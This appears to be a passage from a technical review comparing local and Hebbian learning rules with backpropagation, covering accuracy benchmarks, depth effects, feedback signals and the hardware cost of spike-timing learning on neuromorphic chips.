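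Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, examined networks in which every layer uses a local rule and only the top layer has access to the targets. The error's gradient depends on the targets and is zero for every weight at an optimum. A lower layer's two-factor rule contains no targets, so the inputs alone determine where its weights settle. If one network sorts photographs into cats and dogs and another sorts the same photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, their lower Hebbian layers end up with the same weights, given the same starting point. Backpropagation would give the two networks different features.

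Baldi and Sadowski conclude that stacked local rules can learn interesting representations but not complex input-output functions. Their result rules out reaching an optimum in general but doesn't establish how far from it a network will end up, so it is compatible with SoftHebb's 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They also compared methods of sending information about the targets back to the deep layers, scoring each by the number of bits about the gradient that each weight receives, divided by the number of operations per weight. Backpropagation scored highest because it gives each weight its own derivative for roughly one operation.

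Training one layer at a time makes mistakes permanent. If the first layer keeps brightness but drops the feature that separates cats from dogs, no later layer can recover that feature. Backpropagation would send an error signal down to the first layer and change its weights. Training all the Hebbian layers together doesn't solve this, because the upper layers still send no error signal down.

A network can compensate by discarding less information, as SoftHebb does with its rapidly widening layers. SoftHebb still gains less from depth than backpropagation does. On CIFAR-10, going from one layer to three raised accuracy by about nine points with SoftHebb and almost 12 with backpropagation.

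Illing stacked several layers of a different Hebbian model and found that the higher layers did not become more useful. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) goes further, calling Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter at the computational level" because it only learns which neurons tend to be active together. SoftHebb's nine-point gain from depth is hard to reconcile with such a strong claim.

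### Hierarchical data and the missing masks

The usual argument for deep networks is that the world is hierarchical, with edges forming parts and parts forming objects. Researchers can study this directly with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial dataset that works like a grammar. Each class is a top-level symbol. Rules replace it with a short string of lower-level symbols, then replace each of those symbols the same way, until only the visible symbols are left.

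If each symbol can be replaced by either of two pairs of symbols, a single class has 128 different strings after three levels of replacement and 32,768 after four. A network that stores whole patterns, as Diehl and Cook's does, would need a huge number of neurons. A deep network can instead learn, layer by layer, which short strings stand for the same symbol.

In *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data*, Delrocq, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two families of biologically plausible rules on this model. Direct-feedback rules, which approximate the backpropagated error with a signal sent straight from the output to each layer, all failed. Layerwise self-supervised rules give each layer its own objective, which requires no labels and no error from the output. They learned the hierarchy from as little data as supervised backpropagation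 needed.

Delrocq and colleagues trace the failure of direct feedback to masking. In backpropagation, an error passes down through a layer only via the neurons that were active for that input. The factor Φ′(zᵢ) in the formula for the error signal does this, since for ReLU it is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one.

A small network shows how a direct-feedback rule can give a neuron the wrong error signal. One lower neuron sends its activity, with a weight of 1, to two upper neurons, A and B. A has a weight of +1 into the output, and B has a weight of −1. For each of two images, the output is too high by 0.5. If only A is active for the first image, the lower neuron pushed the output up, so its error signal should be +0.5. If only B is active for the second image, the lower neuron pushed the output down, so its error signal should be −0.5. A direct-feedback rule multiplies the output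 error by a fixed weight, so the lower neuron gets the same signal for both images. With a feedback weight of 1, that signal is right for the first image but has the wrong sign for the second.

Adding the masks would mean sending the error back through a copy of the network in which each error unit switches on and off with its forward counterpart. Direct feedback was meant to avoid such a copy. The layerwise rules don't need one, because no error has to travel through the layers above.

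The grammar also suits layerwise learning. Two strings that stand for the same symbol appear in the same contexts, so a layer can in principle group them without labels. Success on this model therefore doesn't guarantee success on photographs, whose structure is less regular.

### Does the shortfall come from locality or from the objective?

The success of the layerwise rules supports the view that Hebbian networks fall behind because they optimise the wrong objective, such as maximising variance, and not because their learning is local. Baldi and Sadowski also treat locality and supervision as separate questions. A rule that uses the label is still local if the label is available at that layer, and an unsupervised rule can depend on distant parts of the network. The parity example also fits this view, because backpropagation without labels would fail there too.

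Illing's thesis gives the reply some support. After the stacked Hebbian layers failed to improve with depth, Illing added a predictive input to each neuron and a broadcast signal, which together turned the rule into a form of self-supervised learning. Networks trained this way built increasingly useful features. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (2020) presents the same idea. But the objective and the information available to each connection changed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

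Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, keeping the network and the objective fixed and changing only how far gradients travel. The objective trains a layer to recognise whether two activity patterns come from altered copies of the same image or from different images. In the local version, every layer had its own copy of this objective and gradients stopped at each layer. In the global version, only the last layer had it and backpropagation trained the whole network. They measured the quality of the features with a linear readout.

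| Dataset | Local | Backpropagation, same objective |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| STL-10 | 78.7% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 36.6% | 37.6% |

Making the rule local lowered accuracy by at most two points here. Changing the objective lowered it more, with the local version falling to 73.2% on CIFAR-10 when the comparison between the patterns ignored where in the image the activity occurred. SoftHebb's 80.3% is also close to what self-supervised backpropagation reached, though on a different network, so much of its gap with supervised backpropagation on CIFAR-10 may come from learning without labels.

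Wu and colleagues can explain part of the match. They proved that the local and backpropagated updates are identical in a linear network whose layers all have the same width and perpendicular weight vectors. Adding ReLU makes the updates differ, most of all in the earliest layers. They also acknowledge that a deeper architecture would improve their backpropagation baseline. The same four researchers wrote the study of hierarchical data, so the two results are not independent.

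*The Price of Locality* reports a similar test with a different objective, Forward-Forward, and the opposite result. The test used a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with labels in every layer. Accuracy was 53.0% when gradients were confined to single layers, rose steadily as they could travel through blocks of two, three, four and six layers, and reached 78.7% when they could travel through all 12. Ordinary backpropagation with a classification error reached 85.7%. About 26 of the 33 points between the single-layer version and backpropagation were therefore closed when gradients could travel through the whole network, and the remaining seven came from the objective and other differences in the recipe. Larger blocks also meant fewer separate objectives and optimisers, so locality may not account for all of the 26 points.

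Purely local rules may fall behind because each layer keeps refining nearly the same features. The strictly local network's error signals varied along only about two independent directions per layer, compared with about 32 under backpropagation. Artificially spreading out the weight updates raised Forward-Forward's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7% on a smaller network, but still left it 21 points behind. Layers that learn at the same time also change one another's inputs, so each must keep adjusting to those changes. Both effects have mathematical proofs, but these assume conditions such as random, independent weights or training that stays close to the starting point.

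*A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes a third experiment, which used a computer search to find a local rule for a self-supervised task on MNIST. The best rule reached an average loss of 17.1, against 5.5 for backpropagation and 22.5 when the first two of the three layers stayed frozen. Training those two layers with the local rule thus reduced the loss about a third as much as training them with backpropagation. The comparison covers only a limited number of training steps, so a longer run might narrow the gap.

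A better objective can make local learning competitive in shallow networks, yet the method may still not benefit from depth. *The Price of Locality* also includes a method that trains each layer on its own classification error, using labels and gradients that stay inside the layer. The scores below are for CIFAR-10, on networks with three, six and nine convolutional layers.

| Training method | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
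|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 79.3% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Classification error at each layer | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Forward-Forward | 48.0% | 52.3% | 54.1% |

With three layers, the layerwise classifier scores three points higher than backpropagation, but with nine layers it scores three points lower. Training pushes each layer to classify immediately, so it doesn't encourage features that only a later layer could use.

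The gap also grows with scale in language models. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With 7 million weights, local classifiers gave a perplexity of 166 and backpropagation 138, a ratio of 1.20. With 124 million weights, the figures were 42 and 28, a ratio of 1.51. Wu and colleagues' near-tie comes from small images and a modest network, so it is unknown whether their objective would do as well at the scale where the other local methods fall furthest behind.

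## How much accuracy does an added feedback signal recover, and at what cost?

A feedback signal can recover most of the accuracy that purely Hebbian rules lose. On SoftHebb's network, ImageNet accuracy rises from 26% to 54% when each Hebbian weight change takes its direction from the backpropagated gradient. Backpropagation reaches 59%. But computing that gradient takes a full backward pass, so the method saves no computation. Other signals, such as a single reward for the whole network or a copy of the label at every layer, need less computation, but their best results come from smaller tasks than ImageNet.

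### Signals that stay inside a layer

The cheapest signals never leave the layer that uses them. CLAPP, short for contrastive local and predictive plasticity, comes from *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*. Each layer sees pairs of inputs, which come either from the same image or from different ones. Besides its ordinary input, every neuron receives a prediction of its activity, which its layer computes from what it saw a moment earlier. The weight change is

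Δw = η · b · p · Φ′(z) · x

Here x is the sending neuron's activity, p is the prediction that reaches the receiving neuron, and Φ′(z) is the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function. The factor b, which is the same for the whole layer, is +1 if both inputs come from the same image, −1 if they come from different images, and 0 if the layer already separates the two cases by a wide enough margin. With x = 1, p = 0.4, a slope of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04 for a matching pair and falls by 0.04 for a mismatched one.

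CLAPP needs no labels and no backward pass, but its predictions need their own connections. In a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, these would double the number of weights. Wu and colleagues' improved version, CLAPP++, adds direct feedback. Their self-supervised rules nearly matched backpropagation on small images.

Latent predictive learning (Halvagal and Zenke, 2023) does not need the mismatched pairs. One part of the rule pulls a neuron's response towards its own response a moment earlier, because successive views usually show the same object. That part alone would eventually make the neuron respond identically to everything, so a Hebbian part pushes the response away from the neuron's average. If a neuron responded with 0.5 a moment ago and responds with 0.7 now, and its average is 0.4, the predictive part lowers the response and the Hebbian part raises it. A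 third part makes neurons in the same layer less likely to become copies of one another.

The strongest ImageNet result for this approach gives up some locality. *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* splits a ResNet-50 into four blocks, each trained with its own self-supervised objective. A linear readout on the resulting features reached 70.5% accuracy, against 71.6% when the whole network was trained on the same objective by backpropagation. Errors still travel backward through the nine to 18 convolutional layers inside each block, so training is local to blocks, not to layers or connections.

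Wider layers may also make up for accuracy lost to local training. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) reports that self-supervised training one layer at a time can compete with backpropagation once the layers are wide enough. As with SoftHebb, the extra weights increase the computation needed to train and use the network.

### One reward for the whole network

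Reward-modulated STDP broadcasts a single reward to every connection. This signal takes almost no resources to send, but it carries little information. A random guess among ten equally likely classes is right one time in ten, so learning whether it was right provides about 0.47 bits on average, compared with 3.3 bits for learning the correct label. With 1,000 classes, the figures are 0.011 and 10 bits.

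The reward is also the same for every connection, including those that pushed towards a different answer. This matters little in a classification layer, where each neuron already belongs to a class. There, reward-modulated STDP nearly matched Goupy and colleagues' competition groups on CIFAR-10, though with four times as many neurons. The shared reward is more of a problem in hidden layers. Lakshmi and colleagues' rule also gives hidden neurons the correct output neuron's spike train, which may be why it did so much better on MNIST than reward-modulated STDP, although the two rules measure activity differently as well.

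BrainProp adds a second signal that identifies which connections contributed to the network's choice. The network usually picks the class with the most active output neuron, but 2% of the time it picks at random. It receives a reward of 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward and the chosen neuron's activity, goes to the whole network. The chosen neuron also sends feedback down through the layers, and only the connections that contributed to the choice change.

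Suppose the output neuron in the earlier toy network stands for the chosen class, and that class is wrong. The neuron's activity is 0.85 and the reward is 0, so the prediction error is −0.85. The first hidden neuron gets feedback of 0.5 through its output weight, so its two input weights change in proportion to −0.85 × 0.5 × (1, 0.5), or about (−0.43, −0.21). Backpropagation also lowered both weights.

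BrainProp learns from a reward signal, but it is still close to backpropagation. If the network tried every possible output once for an image, the weight changes would add up to the backpropagation update. The feedback also takes about as much arithmetic as a backward pass, and its connections have to mirror the forward ones. BrainProp's advantage is that it can learn without being given the right answer.

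Finding the right answer by trial and error takes a long time when there are many classes. Van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte tested BrainProp on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels in *Curriculum Design for Scalable Biologically Plausible Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a network with seven convolutional and two fully connected layers. Plain BrainProp averaged 6.4% accuracy. Two of its five runs failed almost immediately, and two others collapsed after more than a thousand passes.

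They then introduced the classes one at a time. The newest class made up 30% of the images, and they added the next one once the network classified at least 75% of the newest class's last 25 images correctly, or after 15 passes. BrainProp's accuracy rose to 30.2%, and all five runs were stable. Backpropagation on the same network reached 35.9% without this curriculum and 43.4% with it, so the gap when both methods use the curriculum is 13 points. BrainProp took 478 passes to converge, compared with 83 for backpropagation.

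### A label at every layer

Training a spiking network requires assigning credit across time as well as across layers. The usual form of surrogate-gradient training, backpropagation through time, stores the network's state at every time step, so its memory use grows as O(TLn) for T time steps, L layers and n neurons per layer. *TESS* (Apolinario, Roy and Frenkel, 2025) replaces that history with traces and generates the learning signal inside each layer.

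Each layer in TESS has a fixed binary matrix that turns its spikes into one score per class. A softmax converts the scores into shares, and the layer subtracts 1 from the correct class's share to get the errors. If a picture shows a dog and the shares are 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the errors are +0.6 and −0.6. The same matrix sends the errors back to the layer's neurons in a different pattern for each class, so different neurons get different signals. Each connection then combines its receiving neuron's signal with traces of recent activity at its two ends. The label has to reach every layer, but no layer needs anything from the layers above it.

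TESS stores at most two traces per neuron, so for L layers of n neurons its memory grows as O(Ln), regardless of input length. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons running for 100 time steps, backpropagation through time stores a million numbers and TESS stores at most 20,000. The experiments used only six to 20 time steps, so the estimated memory saving was smaller, a factor of three to ten.

The test network was VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, with the same settings for both methods.

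| Dataset | TESS | Backpropagation through time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| DVS Gesture | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| DVS-CIFAR10 | 75.0% | 76.4% |

These are far better than any STDP results on the same kinds of data. The baseline is reasonably strong, though the best published network that Apolinario and colleagues list for DVS-CIFAR10 reached 83.2%.

Apolinario and colleagues also report 205 to 661 times fewer multiply-adds than backpropagation through time. That figure covers only the learning signal and was calculated from formulas, not measured. At each time step, backpropagation sends errors through all n² weights of a layer of n neurons, while TESS needs 2Cn multiply-adds for C classes. For 1,000 neurons and ten classes, that is one million multiply-adds against 20,000. But the forward pass and the weight changes still involve all one million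 weights. By the operation count used earlier for ordinary processors, the total for the layer falls from three million to about two million. Spikes make some of the remaining operations require less computation, but for both methods.

The TESS learning rule can include a term for inputs that arrive after the receiving neuron was active. Classical STDP weakens a synapse when spikes occur in this order. Apolinario and colleagues compared adding this term, omitting it and subtracting it, as STDP would. On CIFAR-100, which consists of still images with artificial spike timing, accuracy was 70.0% with the term added, 68.2% without it and 62.5% with it subtracted. On the two event-camera datasets, where the timing is real, the choice made less than a point of difference, so subtracting the term had no clear benefit.

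### Errors sent straight to hidden neurons

e-prop, which Bellec and colleagues introduced in 2020, also replaces stored history with traces, but its learning signal comes from the output. At every time step, the network compares its output with the target and sends the errors directly to each hidden neuron. Each connection multiplies its neuron's signal by an eligibility trace and adds up the products. If the trace is 0.4 and then 0.3, and the signal is +0.5 and then −0.2, the sum is 0.14, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.014. e-prop ignores the effects that a spike has on the error through other neurons' later spikes.

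This three-factor form suits neuromorphic chips because it runs entirely forward in time, and Intel's Loihi 2 can run rules of this type. It can need a lot of memory, though. Apolinario and colleagues count one trace per connection, or O(Ln²) for L layers of n neurons. In the example with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, e-prop would store ten million numbers, ten times as many as backpropagation through time stores for 100 time steps. By this count, e-prop saves memory only when the input has more time steps than a layer has neurons.

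*Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares backpropagation through time, e-prop and DECOLLE on identical networks. DECOLLE trains each layer on the error of its own fixed random readout, so it resembles TESS. The networks had hidden layers of 120 and 84 neurons for N-MNIST, and a single hidden layer of 400 for TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. The recurrent versions add connections within layers.

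| Training method | N-MNIST, feedforward | N-MNIST, recurrent | TIMIT, feedforward | TIMIT, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 97.1% | 97.8% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| e-prop | 96.8% | 96.4% | 51.1% | 55.0% |
| DECOLLE | 93.6% | 90.5% | 42.3% | 45.7% |

e-prop lost at most two points, and DECOLLE between 3.5 and 11. Lin and colleagues read this as a trade-off between accuracy and locality, but the test favours e-prop. Their version sends errors back through copies of the forward weights. With one hidden layer, those copies carry the same error that backpropagation would send at that time step, so e-prop's only disadvantage on TIMIT is what it ignores about time. The benchmark can't show how direct errors fare in deeper networks.

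Other evidence on depth is less encouraging. Apolinario and colleagues cite an accuracy loss of about 16 points on CIFAR-10 for a five-layer network trained with direct feedback alignment. *The Price of Locality* attributes such losses to random feedback weights, which distort the signal more as depth grows. Direct feedback failed completely in Delrocq and colleagues' study of hierarchical data.

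DECOLLE's accuracy also depends heavily on the network. Lin and colleagues list an earlier DECOLLE score of 98.9% on N-MNIST with three convolutional layers, five points above their own best. DECOLLE's low accuracy in the benchmark therefore doesn't mean that layers always lose accuracy when they learn from their own classifiers, and TESS is a clear counterexample.

Lin and colleagues also found that local learning rules may make a network more resistant to some attacks. They changed the inputs slightly in the directions most likely to cause mistakes, which they calculated from a non-spiking copy of the network. At one strength of this attack on N-MNIST, the feedforward network's accuracy fell to 4.3% when trained with backpropagation through time, 12.3% with e-prop and 28.6% with DECOLLE. The advantage disappeared when they tampered with the training data instead.

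### Targets sent backward as activity

Feedback can also be ordinary activity instead of error values. *Supervised Hebbian learning in Deep Counterstream Associative Networks* (Knoblauch, 2026) proposes a network that sends a wave of activity forward from the image and, after a mistake, another backward from the correct class. The two waves meet at one of the hidden layers, and Hebbian learning links the patterns on either side. The same neurons carry both waves, and the backward connections don't have to copy the forward ones.

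A global reward-like factor controls learning. It strengthens the active connections after a correct answer, weakens them after a wrong one, and then strengthens the connections that the two waves activate. In Knoblauch's experiments, the network needed all three changes to reach its best accuracy.

The rule bases each weight on how often the two neurons are active together. If p and q are the fractions of inputs for which the sender and the receiver are active, and r is the fraction for which both are, the weight is

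w = log[ r · (1 − p − q + r) / ((p − r) · (q − r)) ]

If each neuron is active for 10% of inputs and they are active together for 1%, as expected by chance, the weight is 0. If they are active together for 5% of inputs, the weight rises to about 2.8.

The backward wave takes little computation because it runs only after mistakes and few neurons are active. In the best version, two neurons in each block of 80 fired, so a processor that skips silent neurons could avoid most of the arithmetic.

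The network reached 94.4% on a black-and-white version of MNIST. That is three points above a linear classifier on ordinary MNIST pixels and slightly below Diehl and Cook's largest unsupervised network. Knoblauch chose the settings by their accuracy on the test images, so the score is somewhat optimistic. Knoblauch also didn't train the same network by backpropagation.

The main obstacle is that the backward wave starts from a class shared by many images, so activating "seven" can't recreate the hidden activity for one particular handwritten seven. Knoblauch's network partly compensates by attaching an output layer to every hidden layer, which shortens each backward wave's path. The most accurate version therefore also gives every layer access to the label.

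### The sign of the gradient

Global-guided Hebbian Learning, the method of Hua and colleagues, uses the most detailed feedback of the methods here, with a separate signal for every weight. The size of each change comes from soft winner-take-all learning with Oja's rule. Its direction comes from the sign of the loss gradient:

Δw = −η · sign(gradient) · | u · (x − y·w) |

Here u is the neuron's softmax share. The published formula has no minus sign and, taken literally, would increase the error.

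In the toy network, the Hebbian part for the first hidden neuron is (0.032, 0.020) at a learning rate of 0.1. The gradients for both weights are positive, so both weights fall by these amounts. Updating all six weights this way lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.75, close to the 0.74 that backpropagation reached. But the size of the step doesn't depend directly on the error. If the output were only 0.01 above the target, backpropagation would make tiny changes, while the Hebbian part would still be about as large as before.

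Hua and colleagues compared the method with backpropagation on the same networks. The Hebbian column gives the result for the better rule where they tested more than one.

| Network | Dataset | Hebbian rule alone | Global-guided | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb's | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| SoftHebb's | CIFAR-100 | 55.9% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| SoftHebb's | ImageNet | 26.1% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
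| FastHebb's | ImageNet | 19.4% | 50.8% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | | 73.1% | 76.0% |

On SoftHebb's network, the sign recovers about 84% of the ImageNet gap and 91% of the much smaller CIFAR-10 gap. The method also works on standard networks not designed for Hebbian learning.

The method tested by Hua and colleagues trains very deep networks without failing, but it gains little accuracy from their depth. On CIFAR-10, it reached 86.7% with a 20-layer ResNet, 87.2% with 110 layers and 87.0% with 1,202. Hua and colleagues give no backpropagation scores for these networks, but the original 2015 ResNet paper, by He and colleagues, reported 91.3% for 20 layers and 93.6% for 110 with backpropagation. The gap therefore seems to grow from about five points to six, although the training recipes may differ.

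To measure what the Hebbian part contributes, Hua and colleagues removed it and changed every weight by the same fixed amount in the direction of the sign. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 81.0% on SoftHebb's network, from 84.0% to 73.4% on FastHebb's, and from 86.7% to 63.2% on ResNet-20. A Hebbian step size is clearly better than a constant one, but the constant-step version also lacked the momentum and error correction that practical sign-based methods use. The experiment didn't include other ways of varying the step, such as scaling it by the input alone, so the advantage may not be specific to Hebbian learning.

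The results don't show that the algorithm can replace backpropagation with less computation, because it computes the full backpropagated gradient and then keeps only its sign. It therefore has all of backpropagation's requirements, and for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the Hebbian part adds about a million multiply-adds per image to backpropagation's three million. Hua and colleagues suggest the method for neuromorphic hardware, but such a chip would need a way to get the signs without backpropagation.

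That source might not need to supply much information. The gradient for a single image is δᵢ·xⱼ, and a sending ReLU neuron's activity xⱼ is never negative. The gradients for all active connections into a neuron therefore have the same sign as its error signal δᵢ, so one bit per neuron would be enough to convey that sign. Hua and colleagues take the sign after summing gradients over a batch, so weights into the same neuron can have different signs, and they don't test a way to get the sign without a backward pass.

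### How much locality does a rule have to give up?

A computer search for learning rules can directly vary how much non-local information a rule uses. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, from November 2026, builds a separate loss for each layer out of simple products of the available inputs, weights and outputs. It trains many small networks with a candidate rule, measures their error on the task, and adjusts the coefficients by backpropagating through the whole training run, though the finished rule needs no backpropagation.

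The researchers could let each layer use only its own quantities, those of the next layer as well, or those of the whole three-layer network. The task was to classify MNIST digits from a single row of 28 pixels, with the sign of the whole row flipped at random so that no linear classifier could solve it. The researchers searched for rules using the digits 0 to 4 and tested the rules they found on 5 to 9.

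With access to the next layer, the discovered rule reached 67% accuracy. Backpropagation reached 71% and a network with a random, frozen first layer reached 63%, so the rule recovered half the difference between them. Fixing the first layer at the data's principal components, which an Oja-type rule would learn, gave 68%, so the discovered rule did no better than classical Hebbian learning in this test. It transferred only partly to a network with a first layer twice as wide, where accuracy dropped and training became less stable.

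For classification, rules that could use information from the next layer clearly beat purely local ones. For reconstructing the input, purely local rules were competitive, presumably because the input itself supplies the target. Rules with access to the whole network could in principle express backpropagation, but the search couldn't find it, and they did worse than rules limited to the next layer.

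Relaxing locality often improves accuracy on hard benchmarks, according to Caviglia and colleagues' survey, but the kind of information each layer receives matters at least as much as how far it travels. BrainProp sends feedback through every layer but scores 13 points below backpropagation on small ImageNet images, because each attempt reveals only whether one guess was right. TESS sends no learning signals between layers but gives each layer the label, and it matches backpropagation on CIFAR-100.

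ImageNet remains the harder test. Only two methods here come within three points of backpropagation on it, and both still send errors backward. Blockwise self-supervised learning does so within large blocks, and Global-guided Hebbian Learning with ResNet-50 does so through the whole network. TESS would be the natural method to try on ImageNet without a backward pass, but its published tests cover at most 100 classes and images of up to 48 by 48 pixels.

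## What does learning by spike timing cost on a neuromorphic chip?

On a chip built for spikes, learning by spike timing can add very little area or energy, but it lowers accuracy. Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018) built ODIN, a research chip with 256 neurons. Each of its connections takes up 0.68 square micrometres, including the circuits for learning. After learning on the chip, ODIN classified 84.5% of small images of handwritten digits correctly and used 15 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per image. With weights trained by gradient descent on another computer, it used the same energy and classified 91.4% correctly.

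### What the chip has to add

A spiking chip that just runs a trained network uses its weights only when a neuron fires. It reads that neuron's outgoing weights and adds them to the voltages of the receiving neurons, so it can store the weights as a table with one row per sending neuron and read a row at a time.

Learning by STDP adds four requirements to a chip. The chip must record when each neuron last fired, as either a trace or a timestamp. It must be able to find a neuron's incoming weights as well as its outgoing ones, because a spike can change both. It also needs a circuit that computes the weight changes, and weights with enough bits to accumulate many small changes.

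The timing record takes little memory if there is one per neuron. In the earlier example of 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, eight-bit traces take up 16,000 bits, while four-bit weights take up four million. Giving every connection its own record takes much more memory. *NeuroCoreX* (Gautam, Date and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source spiking design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. The design stores an eight-bit timer and two control bits beside each eight-bit weight, so learning raises the memory per connection from 8 bits to at least 18.

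### Finding a neuron's incoming weights

When a sending neuron fires, STDP weakens its connections to receivers that fired shortly before. Those weights are in the row of the weight table that the chip is already reading. When a receiving neuron fires, STDP strengthens the connections from senders that fired shortly before. Those weights are spread over the table, one in each sender's row, so the chip has to read a column.

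Ordinary memory is bad at reading columns because each read returns several neighbouring cells from the same row. ODIN's memory packs eight connections into each word, so reading a row of 256 takes 32 reads. Reading a column would take 256, each fetching eight connections to use one. The gap is wider in ODIN's successor, *MorphIC* (Frenkel, Legat and Bol, 2019), which has one-bit weights. Each word holds 128 connections, so reading a row of 512 takes four reads, while a column would take 512.

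Backpropagation has the same problem when its backward pass reads the weights in transposed order. Textbook STDP has it too, even though it sends no errors backward.

In NeuroCoreX, column access limits the size of the network. Its memory clock runs 1,000 times as fast as its neuron clock, which leaves 1,000 memory cycles for each neuron update. A neuron that fires may need one pass through its row and another through its column, and with 500 neurons the two passes take all 1,000 cycles. Gautam and colleagues therefore put the limit at about 500 neurons, even with unlimited memory, and the version they built has 100.

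Sparse networks make the problem worse. *Memory-Efficient Synaptic Connectivity for Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (Pedroni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of storing connections. Suppose 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers have only a tenth of the possible connections between them, with eight-bit weights. A full table takes eight million bits, while a compressed list that stores the receiver's address next to each weight takes about 1.8 million. Reading one neuron's outgoing weights from this list takes about 100 steps, but finding its incoming weights can mean searching all 100,000 entries. A second list, sorted by receiver, would solve this but double the memory.

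One solution is custom memory that can be read by row or by column. A 2011 chip by Seo and colleagues used it for STDP with one-bit weights and fitted about 80,000 connections into a square millimetre. MorphIC fits 738,000 in the same area with standard memory, although its 65-nanometre process has larger transistors than the earlier chip's 45-nanometre process. Other design choices may account for part of the difference. Two-way memory also needs a full table, with an entry for every possible connection, so it doesn't help sparse networks.

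ODIN avoids reading columns by changing the learning rule. Its rule, spike-driven synaptic plasticity (SDSP), changes weights only when the sending neuron fires. The weight rises by one step if the receiver's voltage is above a threshold at that moment, and falls by one step if it is below. A neuron with a high voltage is likely to fire soon, so the rule uses the voltage in place of the later spike that STDP would wait for. The rule also uses a "calcium" value, which rises whenever the receiver fires and then leaks away. If this value is too low or too high, the weights don't change, so a neuron that already responds strongly stops learning.

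SDSP uses only the state of the receiving neurons, which the chip has to read anyway to deliver the spike. It isn't quite STDP, though. Pedroni and colleagues object that a receiving neuron's voltage is only a proxy for when it spikes, and often misses fine differences in timing.

Their own solution keeps STDP but delays the strengthening. Suppose the timing window is eight steps long, the sender fires at step 0 and the receiver fires at step 5. Textbook STDP would strengthen the connection at step 5, which requires a column read. The delayed version waits until the sender's timer runs out at step 8, then reads the sender's row. The receiver's timer shows that it fired three steps ago, so the gap was five steps, and the chip raises the weight by the same amount as textbook STDP would have. The delay is harmless because the weight has no effect until the sender fires again. If that happens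 before step 8, the chip applies the pending change first.

In a simulation with 256 senders and 256 receivers, this method produced exactly the same spikes as ordinary STDP, provided that each neuron had enough timers to record every spike in the window. With a 16-step window and at least four steps between spikes, each neuron needed four timers. With one timer per neuron, some strengthening was lost and the network's activity gradually declined.

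Larger systems use rougher versions of the same idea. Intel's Loihi updates its weights at regular intervals, so a spike can arrive before the latest weight change takes effect. SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors, updates weights only when the sending neuron fires, so it stays close to STDP only if sending neurons fire often.

### Simpler timing curves

The exponential curve in the STDP formula is hard to compute in a small circuit, so NeuroCoreX replaces it with a rectangle. If the receiving neuron fires within a set time after the sending neuron, the weight rises by a fixed amount, whatever the exact gap. If the order is reversed, the weight falls by a fixed amount.

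Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this simplification behaves much like the exponential curve when weights have more than six bits. Their own results don't settle whether it does. NeuroCoreX scored 68% on a set of 8-by-8-pixel digits, the same as a software simulator, but it used weights from the simulator, with on-chip learning switched off. They switched on-chip learning on for a small network that sorts 84 scientific papers by topic, and the weights drifted away from those in the simulator, which used the exponential curve and 64-bit numbers. They conclude that the learning settings need separate tuning for the hardware.

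*ITP-STDP* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shape of the curve but makes it halve with every time step. Each neuron records its spikes in a register of bits, where a 1 marks a spike and the bits move one place to the right at each step. The register's value, read as a binary fraction, is the size of the weight change. If a sender fired three steps ago, its register holds 0.001 in binary, or 0.125. If it also fired one step ago, the register holds 0.101, or 0.625, the sum of both contributions.

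Multiplying the result by 1.5, which takes one shift and one addition, brings the curve closer to the exponential one, cutting the average deviation from 4.45% of the curve's range to 0.49%. Each weight change then takes two shifts and two additions, instead of the exponential, multiplication and addition that ordinary STDP needs.

Xia and colleagues chose a register that holds seven time steps because 99% of the gaps between spikes in their four datasets were no longer than that. The gaps were short partly because the input code makes the brightest pixel fire at almost every step. Sparser spikes would need a longer register.

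In software tests, accuracy barely changed:

| Dataset | Original STDP | ITP-STDP without the correction | ITP-STDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.15% | 97.97% | 98.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.19% | 91.12% | 91.08% |
| DVS Gesture | 81.71% | 81.83% | 81.48% |
| Motor faults | 90.13% | 89.42% | 90.30% |

These networks learned by a combination of STDP and gradient descent, so the table is weak evidence about the timing curve. In a mathematical model of a single connection, leaving out the correction moved the weight's resting point by 20% to 33%, but it lowered the networks' accuracy by less than a percentage point. Either such networks tolerate large errors in STDP or most of their learning came from gradient descent.

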